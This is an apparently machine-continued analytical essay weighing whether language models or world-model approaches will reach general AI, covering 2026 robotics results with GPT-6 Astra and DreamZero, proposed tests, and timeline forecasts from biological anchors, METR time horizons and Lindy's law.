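In May 2026 the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* called it an open question whether video models make better robots than language models of the same size. Later results conflict too much to answer it, and the comparisons did not equalize the computation spent on pretraining. A fair test would count that computation and use real robots, unfamiliar tasks and an outside evaluator. Scores on familiar tasks can be misleading. Kadam and Parsa describe two vision-language-action models that scored above 90 per cent on a popular benchmark but fell to 0 when testers moved the objects slightly.

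A clear win for DreamZero would favour the general broad-only position but not LeCun's version of it, because DreamZero generates video, which he considers wasteful. LeWAM and V-JEPA 2 are closer to his design, but nobody has tested them on as wide a range of tasks as DreamZero.

### Astra as a robot controller

GPT-6 Astra unexpectedly turned out to be good at controlling robots itself. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that people tried it on robots because it had suddenly become much better at 3D modelling. This is the kind of transfer between skills that the narrow thesis depends on.

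In early tests, Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). On 16 two-armed tasks set by the robotics company XDOF, with 30 attempts at each, it averaged 19.6 per cent. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

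LeCun had dismissed language models for real signals such as video, so he should have found this result unlikely. Suppose someone had given the result a probability of 0.4 if the narrow thesis were true and 0.2 under each of the other views. Their probability for the narrow thesis would then rise from 0.5 to 0.67, a much bigger change than the famous proof produced.

Critics can reply that ordinary software handles much of the robot's control, since Astra typically specifies where the gripper should go and a program calculates how to bend the joints. It is also unclear how much of Astra's training data was video. If its physical skill came mainly from video, the robot results would support the broad thesis but not the narrow one.

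The conditions of the tests also helped Astra. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a demanding simulated benchmark, when Astra could study demonstrations and take ten times the usual number of steps. With the usual number of steps, the rate was roughly a third as high. Extra steps let Astra retry after a mistake, but a real robot can't always try again, for example after dropping a glass.

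Astra is also slow. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot maker Galbot, reports that a 30-second run on legs took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation had to pause for nearly three hours in total to wait for the responses. *VICTR* (2026) and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) both conclude that Astra understands tasks well but can't yet carry them out reliably.

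The best robots may end up combining both approaches. π0.7 contains a language model, but it can also use a world model that generates pictures of what each step should achieve. Developers trained it to move food from a fridge to a microwave, and it needed those pictures to do the reverse. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares the same language-model planner with and without a world model, and attributes the improvement to the world model and the search through possible actions. If a robot of this kind succeeded, only the removal test could show how much each approach contributed.

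### LeCun's own challenges

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun again pointed out that nobody has built a level 5 self-driving car or a robot that can do tasks without any training (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Both points are correct, but they hardly distinguish the theses, because companies have tried to build level 5 cars with cameras, simulators, maps and hand-written rules, and every method has fallen short.

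Level 5, the top of the industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself wherever and whenever a person could. Today's driverless taxis are at level 4, so they drive themselves only in areas and conditions chosen by their operators. LeCun's teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely everywhere either. A better test than level 5 would limit practice. Developers could pretrain the car however they liked, but it would then get only 20 hours of driving before taking an ordinary driving test in an unfamiliar city.

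LeCun expects a system with a good world model to pass first. Supporters of the narrow thesis needn't expect a language model to pass at all, since driving is a small part of cognitive work, but a pass would considerably strengthen their case. This could happen, as in 2024 the taxi company Waymo described an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. Developers would have to disclose any driving video used in pretraining, because the losing side could object that the winner's pretraining had included a great deal of it.

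For housework, the equivalent test is a list of chores in a home the robot has never seen, with no demonstrations and no remote operator. π0.7 comes closest. It usually succeeded in following sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. But when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did only part of the job until a person talked it through each step, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). The company had found only a few loosely related recordings in the training data, including two of robots closing air fryers. A task that looks new may therefore not be entirely unseen, which makes a success easy for a sceptic to dismiss.

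Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra had trouble working out unfamiliar mechanisms in a simulated home, and sometimes left the refrigerator open after moving on to the next step. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, still expects rapid progress. He said in October that robots might tidy rooms on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7 might solve the whole problem (徐, 2026, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*). This prediction is useful because it has a date and names a type of system. If a language model is tidying ordinary homes by the end of 2027, LeCun will have lost one of his own challenges. If a world-model robot does it within a few months of the language model, that will mostly support the broad thesis.

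### A stall in language models

The narrow thesis would be in doubt if language models stopped improving while another method kept improving with the same amount of computation. Both parts are necessary, because a stall alone could mean that chips had become scarce or that neural networks in general had reached a limit.

The test should use tasks that are still hard, which rules out ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators could choose the tasks in advance and plot each method's score against its total computation, including pretraining. Supporters of the narrow thesis should expect the curve for language models to keep rising until it reaches human level. Critics should expect it to flatten before then on at least some kinds of cognitive work, though most of them don't say when.

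Language models show no sign of stalling so far. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, at roughly 40 minutes a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

There is very little evidence on how the alternatives scale. DreamZero's progress on easy tasks rose from 21 to 50 per cent when its developers replaced a 5-billion-parameter video model with a 14-billion-parameter one, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. No one has trained a JEPA with nearly as much computation as a leading language model. Funding is also moving towards general models. In November OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into other divisions, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). If nobody funds a comparison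 at equal scale, critics will be able to blame every defeat of the alternatives on a lack of money.

### Learning that lasts

The narrow thesis as dated here is that a model with fixed weights and good notes can do nearly all cognitive work. Patel expects such a model to fail in jobs where skill builds up over months. An employer could test this by giving one copy of a model one such job for six months and letting it keep notes. A second copy would also update its weights, and a third would start fresh at the end. All three would then do tasks that none had seen, alongside a person who started the job when the first two copies did.

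If the copy with notes kept pace with the person, Patel's objection would fail. If only the copy that updated its weights kept pace, the dated thesis would probably be false, but the result would lend little support to LeCun's view, because that copy would still have learned mainly from text.

*Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) offers a small preview, in which a robot had to press an elevator button. In simulation, records of an earlier success reduced the robot's average time by 68.6 per cent. On a real robot, experience from the simulation halved the time. Astra also wrote a short program that the researchers could save and reuse. But pressing one button is an easy skill to record, and in the larger study of 12 benchmarks, what Astra had written down about one task helped much less with different tasks.

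### Original work without a checker

Planning a company's strategy and choosing a research question are closer to the core of general AI than folding T-shirts, and they are the tasks on which LeCun is most pessimistic about language models. The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe between verifiable and open-ended tasks should persist as models improve if he is right, but eventually close if the narrow thesis is true.

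A panel of judges could compare proposals from people and models without knowing who wrote them, but a polished proposal might still be a bad idea. A stronger test would be to carry out a random sample of proposals from each group and measure the results a year or two later. The sample has to be random because funding only the proposals judges like would leave out good ideas they failed to recognize.

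Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose that half of the human projects succeed and 40 per cent of the model's do. The organizers would need nearly 400 projects from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to stop people from improving the model's plans while carrying them out. No trial like this has settled the matter, and most of the evidence still comes from graders who read finished documents.

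Success by language models would be strong evidence for the narrow thesis. Failure would be less informative than critics might hope, since a world model would also need some way to score a plan. Critics would have to show that another neural network could do better before treating the failure as evidence for the broad-only position.

### A deadline of 2030 to 2032

One participant in a forum discussion said that if language models haven't fully automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, that should be a "huge update" towards the view that progress needs a new paradigm. The participant was replying to someone who gave language models about a 65 per cent chance of being the main route to general AI, or at least to automated AI research, if general AI arrives before 2035.

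The dates come from two expected limits. Computation can't keep growing at its recent rate after about 2030 unless companies build many more chip factories, and the easily available text will run out at around the same time. If language models haven't automated research before this growth slows, they are less likely to do it afterwards. The argument is reasonable but weaker than it was, because Kaplan reports that recent progress has come mainly from better algorithms. Researchers can keep improving algorithms after growth in computation slows, though with fewer resources for experiments.

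Suppose the probability of missing the deadline is 0.2 on the narrow thesis, 0.7 on the broad-only position and 0.9 if no neural network will be enough. A miss would then lower the probability of the narrow thesis from 0.5 to 0.21, but that of the broad thesis only from 0.9 to 0.81. If language models met the deadline, the probability of the narrow thesis would rise to 0.75. It wouldn't rise further because a language model might automate AI research while remaining poor at other cognitive work, and that research might produce a different kind of system that replaces it.

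The deadline also needs a definition of "automate." It could mean that AI does all the work while people choose the goals, or that a laboratory makes progress at the same speed with no researchers. The second is easier to test, at least in principle, by removing the people from a well-defined project for several months and comparing its progress with that of a similar project that kept them. Both sides should agree on the definition before AI does nearly all the research.

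### Results that would count against the broad thesis

Some failures would count against both theses because every kind of neural network shares them. Vision-language-action models do badly when the camera moves. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which world-action models handled noise and changes in lighting better but were also vulnerable to changes in geometry. LeWorldModel failed when the background changed colour.

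Suppose these weaknesses persist until 2035, despite a thousand times more computation and much more varied data. The probability of that outcome might be 0.1 under the narrow thesis, 0.1 under the broad-only position and 0.5 if no neural network will be enough. The probability that neural networks will fall short would then rise from 0.1 to 0.36, and the probability of the broad thesis would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. The narrow thesis and the broad-only position would both become less likely, but the odds between them would stay at 5 to 4. Failures of this kind, which critics of language models often cite, are therefore no reason to prefer a JEPA.

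A system that doesn't use gradient descent could also weaken the broad thesis. For example, a program search with hand-written rules, or the undiscovered learning algorithm that Byrnes expects, might match the best neural networks on a wide range of cognitive work at a thousandth of the cost. That would be good evidence that another method will reach general AI first. The case against the thesis would be much stronger if neural networks had also stopped improving.

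## What each thesis implies for when general AI arrives

Someone who thinks language models will fall short still doesn't know whether general AI is five years away or fifty. That depends on how long another method would take, a question that gets much less attention than the faults of language models.

### A weighted forecast

The chance that general AI arrives by a given date is a weighted sum over three cases: the narrow thesis is true, only the broad thesis is true, or neither is. For the end of 2031, five years after December 2026, the sum is

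P(by 2031) = P(narrow) × P(by 2031 if narrow) + P(broad-only) × P(by 2031 if broad-only) + P(neither) × P(by 2031 if neither)

Take the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 from the earlier illustration. Suppose that general AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2031 in the first case, 30 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the third. The three terms are then 30, 12 and 0.5 points, and the forecast is 42.5 per cent. (The first chance is well below 100 per cent because language models could be good enough in the end and still need until 2040.)

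Suppose LeCun largely persuades the forecaster, who moves 0.3 of the weight from the narrow thesis to the broad-only position. The forecaster used to think language models would probably be enough and now thinks they probably won't, yet the forecast falls only to 33.5 per cent. The second column of figures shows the forecasts if a new method has only a 10 per cent chance of producing general AI by 2031.

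| Weights for narrow, broad-only and neither | New method has a 30% chance by 2031 | New method has a 10% chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 33.5% | 19.5% |

Doubting language models lowers the forecast by 9 points, and expecting a long delay lowers it by 8. Doing both lowers it by 23, because the delay matters more to someone who is counting on the new method. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar ones. A full argument for long timelines therefore needs a case that the new method will take a long time, as well as a case against language models. The AAAI survey, for example, covered whether current approaches would scale to general AI, and its result implies nothing about dates without a view on what comes next.

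### What biological anchors assumes

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was the best-known forecast of its time, and it depends only on the broad thesis. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains its method. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train general AI and how fast the available computation was growing, then worked out when there would be enough. She counted better algorithms as extra computation. The "anchors" were guesses at the amount needed, most of them based on the human brain. The largest, 10⁴⁵ operations, was a guess at all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution.

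A stripped-down version fits on one line. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. If general AI needs the equivalent of 10³⁵, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, and

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, which gives 22 years and a date of 2042. The real rate was about 10.7-fold, which gives 12 years and a date of 2032. Cotra's full model also gave weight to much larger targets, and its median fell in the 2050s. Most of the error in the growth rate came from assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, a figure based mainly on a single paper about image classifiers. They improved by about 200 per cent a year. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

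The calculation doesn't depend on text, so a JEPA trained with 10³⁵ operations would satisfy it as well as a language model would. But someone who holds the broad-only position should correct for algorithmic progress that might not carry over. At the observed rates, bigger budgets and cheaper chips multiplied the available computation by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2026, and better algorithms made it about 730 times as effective. A JEPA could use the same chips, but the algorithms came largely from work on language models. If none of them carried over, the forecast date would be a little under three years later, provided the new method then improved at the same pace.

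The model also forecasts only when enough computation will be available, and having enough in 2030 won't help researchers who don't yet know what to train. Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite objection to Cotra's original date. He argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. Deep learning then progressed faster than Cotra expected, so Yudkowsky's claim hasn't been tested.

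A more common objection is that nobody knows how much computation general AI needs. The forum post *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calls this the hard part, and notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, praised Cotra's model but replaced its anchors with his own estimates. The objection is fair, but it does less damage when growth is 10.7-fold a year, because an estimate of the computation needed that is ten times too low makes the predicted date only about a year too early.

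### What the length of tasks assumes

Another popular method depends much more on the narrow thesis. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures the tasks that language-model agents can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year.

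Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, an increase of about 21-fold, takes 31 months at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Alexander reports the *AI 2027* team's guess that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself, so a month is a reasonable milestone.

*METR Time Horizons* derives a median of three years to general AI from the faster trend, but expects the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their total spending, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total.

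Each point on the curve represents a language model, tested mostly on software tasks that a computer can score. If language models stop improving before they reach general AI, the curve will flatten, and it can't be used to predict when another method would take over. The curve is also weak evidence about work that a computer can't score, however long the tasks get.

The extrapolation allows for changes in method, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated in 2024 on two measures, by 90 per cent in April on one and by 40 per cent in October on METR's. Developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning at roughly that time. The extrapolation therefore assumes that developers will keep finding additions as good as those, as the weak form of the narrow thesis requires.

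### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander granted for the sake of argument that language models can never become general AI, but denied that this makes general AI far off. He asked how far back researchers would have to go. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects language models, so if he is right, general AI would require an advance about as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old. If deep learning can't lead to general AI either, the advance would have to be as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, 16 years before the essay.

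He then applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. It follows from assuming that today is a random point in the interval between one advance and the next. There is then a 10 per cent chance that today falls in the first tenth of the interval, in which case at least nine times as long remains as has already passed. In general, if *a* years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is

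P(wait longer than *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The median wait is *a*, which is nine years for an advance like the transformer and 16 for one like deep learning. The chance that the wait is over reaches 25 per cent when *a*/(*a* + *t*) is 0.75, so *t* is a third of *a*. This gives Alexander's figures of three years and about five. He points out that many people who believe in language models expect general AI in about three to five years.

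The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on which advance you count from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024. The table applies the rule to four of them. Its last column allows two years for scaling up the new method, so the advance has to come within three years.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 3 years |
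|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% | 60% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% | 16% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% | 5% |

If language models lack only an addition like chain of thought, general AI should arrive soon. If the missing idea is as fundamental as the multi-layer network, most people alive today may not live to see it. The critics disagree about which of these rows is right, and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

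In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 25 per cent chance of a comparable advance within three years. By Alexander's dates, the next one took another 34 years. This doesn't refute the rule, which would have given a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, but it shows how long the wait can be. The rule now gives a 50 per cent chance that the next advance like the transformer will come after 2035.

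A bigger weakness is that the rule predicts when the next advance of a certain size will come, and that advance may not be the one general AI needs. The next advance after the transformer could be very useful for designing drugs but not for planning a product launch. LeCun also says that several conceptual breakthroughs are missing. If two advances like the transformer must come one after the other, and the nine-year rule applies to each, the chance of having both within five years is only about 8 per cent.

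Alexander anticipates the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which has tended to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems will soon join them. He therefore expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies. But most of those researchers work on language models, and Alexander himself argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing anything else while scaling still works. If so, much of the field's growth does little to advance the alternative, at least for now.

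He expects this to change quickly if scaling fails, after a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the proposals they already have. That is plausible for a method that someone has already demonstrated on a small scale, but less so for one that nobody has thought of yet.

### How long scaling up would take

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have, so a new method could go from paper to product much faster.

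OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence that laboratories can move computation quickly. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models. Within a week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent, but the company offset about 85 per cent of the drop by assigning more processors to other models. OpenAI already knew how to train those other models, though. With an unfamiliar method, its engineers would first have to find out which settings work at scale.

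Data could take longer to assemble than computing power. The text used to train transformers already existed, but records of actions and their results are scarce, and an agent that learns mainly from its own experience needs time to gain that experience.

The delay therefore depends on how much of today's systems a new paradigm can reuse. Alexander suggests that a new paradigm will probably start wherever language models stop, and progress at the same rate. This fits Patel's objection well, because if the missing ability is continual learning, developers can add it to a model already trained in mathematics, law and Python, and two years might be plenty. It fits LeCun's much less well, because a world model that can push a block across a table would still have to learn nearly everything language models can do, unless developers combined the two. A 30 per cent chance of general AI by 2031 seems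 reasonable if it requires an addition to language models, and 10 per cent if it requires starting again.

### Language models that find their own successor

All of this assumes that people do the searching. If language models can do AI research, they might help find the method that replaces them sooner. Under the nine-year rule, if they doubled the pace of the search, five calendar years would count as ten, and the chance of an advance like the transformer within those five years would rise from 36 to 53 per cent.

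The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than it seemed or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks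 than others. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of that guess, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted.

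Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the result means more than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling:

1. Models improve through more computation and through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three.
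2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computation takes 3², or nine times as much labour. The range is four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

A tenfold increase in labour means that each researcher can, in effect, do ten days of work in one. This is very different from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the gain from their internal models at about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to tenfold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

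The estimate depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. If labour accounted for 70 per cent of algorithm discovery instead of half, tripling the output would take only about five times as much labour. Other estimates from the same year are also far lower. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. That figure covers only part of researchers' work, and the models have improved a lot since, but a rise from 1.6 to 10 in about seven months would be extraordinary. It's safer to conclude that the gain is large than to rely on the tenfold figure.

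### What the models do and don't do in a laboratory

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. It also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The agents wrote code, watched training runs and fixed technical problems so well that one team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. But very little of their output was high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

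In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same title, covering the work agents did alone. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code to run models.

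Language models already speed up AI research a good deal, mainly by running experiments that people have chosen. This helps most when improving a known method, where a better benchmark score shows that a change worked. Deciding to replace next-token prediction with an untried objective is closer to the open-ended work they are worst at. Early versions of a better method may also score badly, as neural networks did for decades, and an agent rewarded for quick gains would drop them. If so, automated research will make language models improve faster but do little for the alternatives.

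On the other hand, an agent that only carries out instructions can still test a thousand unlikely ideas for every one a team of people could test, and some of those people are looking for alternatives. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading most of the company's research by mid-2027 and the work plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

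If this route works, the disagreement about language models matters less for the date. Suppose that automated research raises the chance of a new method producing general AI by 2031 from 30 to 50 per cent, and leave the other chances as they were. The forecaster who gives the narrow thesis 0.5 now arrives at 50.5 per cent, and the one who gives it 0.2 arrives at 47.5 per cent. The gap between them has shrunk from 9 points to 3. (Automated research would presumably help language models as well, which would widen it again somewhat.)

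### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts by well-known people show the same thing less tidily. The table lists some of them with what each person thinks of language models.

| | View of language models | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Scaling has worked and will probably continue to | "Powerful AI" possibly within one to two years, possibly much later | January 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Essential, but one or two breakthroughs may be missing | 50% chance of general AI by about 2030 | July 2025 |
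| Dwarkesh Patel | Unable to learn on the job | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | June 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalize much worse than people | 5 to 20 years to a system that learns as well as people do | November 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | The wrong foundation | Not within two years; about a decade for world models to mature | 2025–26 |

The critics tend to expect general AI later than Amodei does. But Patel, who wrote *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, gave a date only about two years after Hassabis's, and Sutskever's range starts in 2030. All of these dates are within about 30 years.

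Soon after leaving Meta, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that general AI will take time and won't arrive next year or the year after. He is often misread as claiming that it is impossible or generations away. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) gives a figure of about a decade for when world models might mature, which may not be when they match people. Even so, that estimate falls in the mid-2030s, near the end of the window Christiano gave in 2016.

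The targets in the table differ, and this affects the dates. Amodei's powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is well above the standard used here, yet his date is the earliest. Sutskever's learner might start with little knowledge and learn its skills on the job, so under a definition based on what a system can do immediately, it would count as general AI only some time after his prediction came true.

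Most of these forecasts are also more than a year old and predate the mathematical results of 2026. Cotra's median forecast moved from the 2050s to 2040 in a 2022 update. Alexander says the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail altogether.

Large surveys change more slowly. The biggest, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For the automation of every occupation, which ought to follow fairly soon, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates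 reasoning models and combines the three cases into one number. If one respondent expected language models to reach general AI by 2030 and another expected an unknown method to reach it by 2060, the forecast would reflect only their dates.
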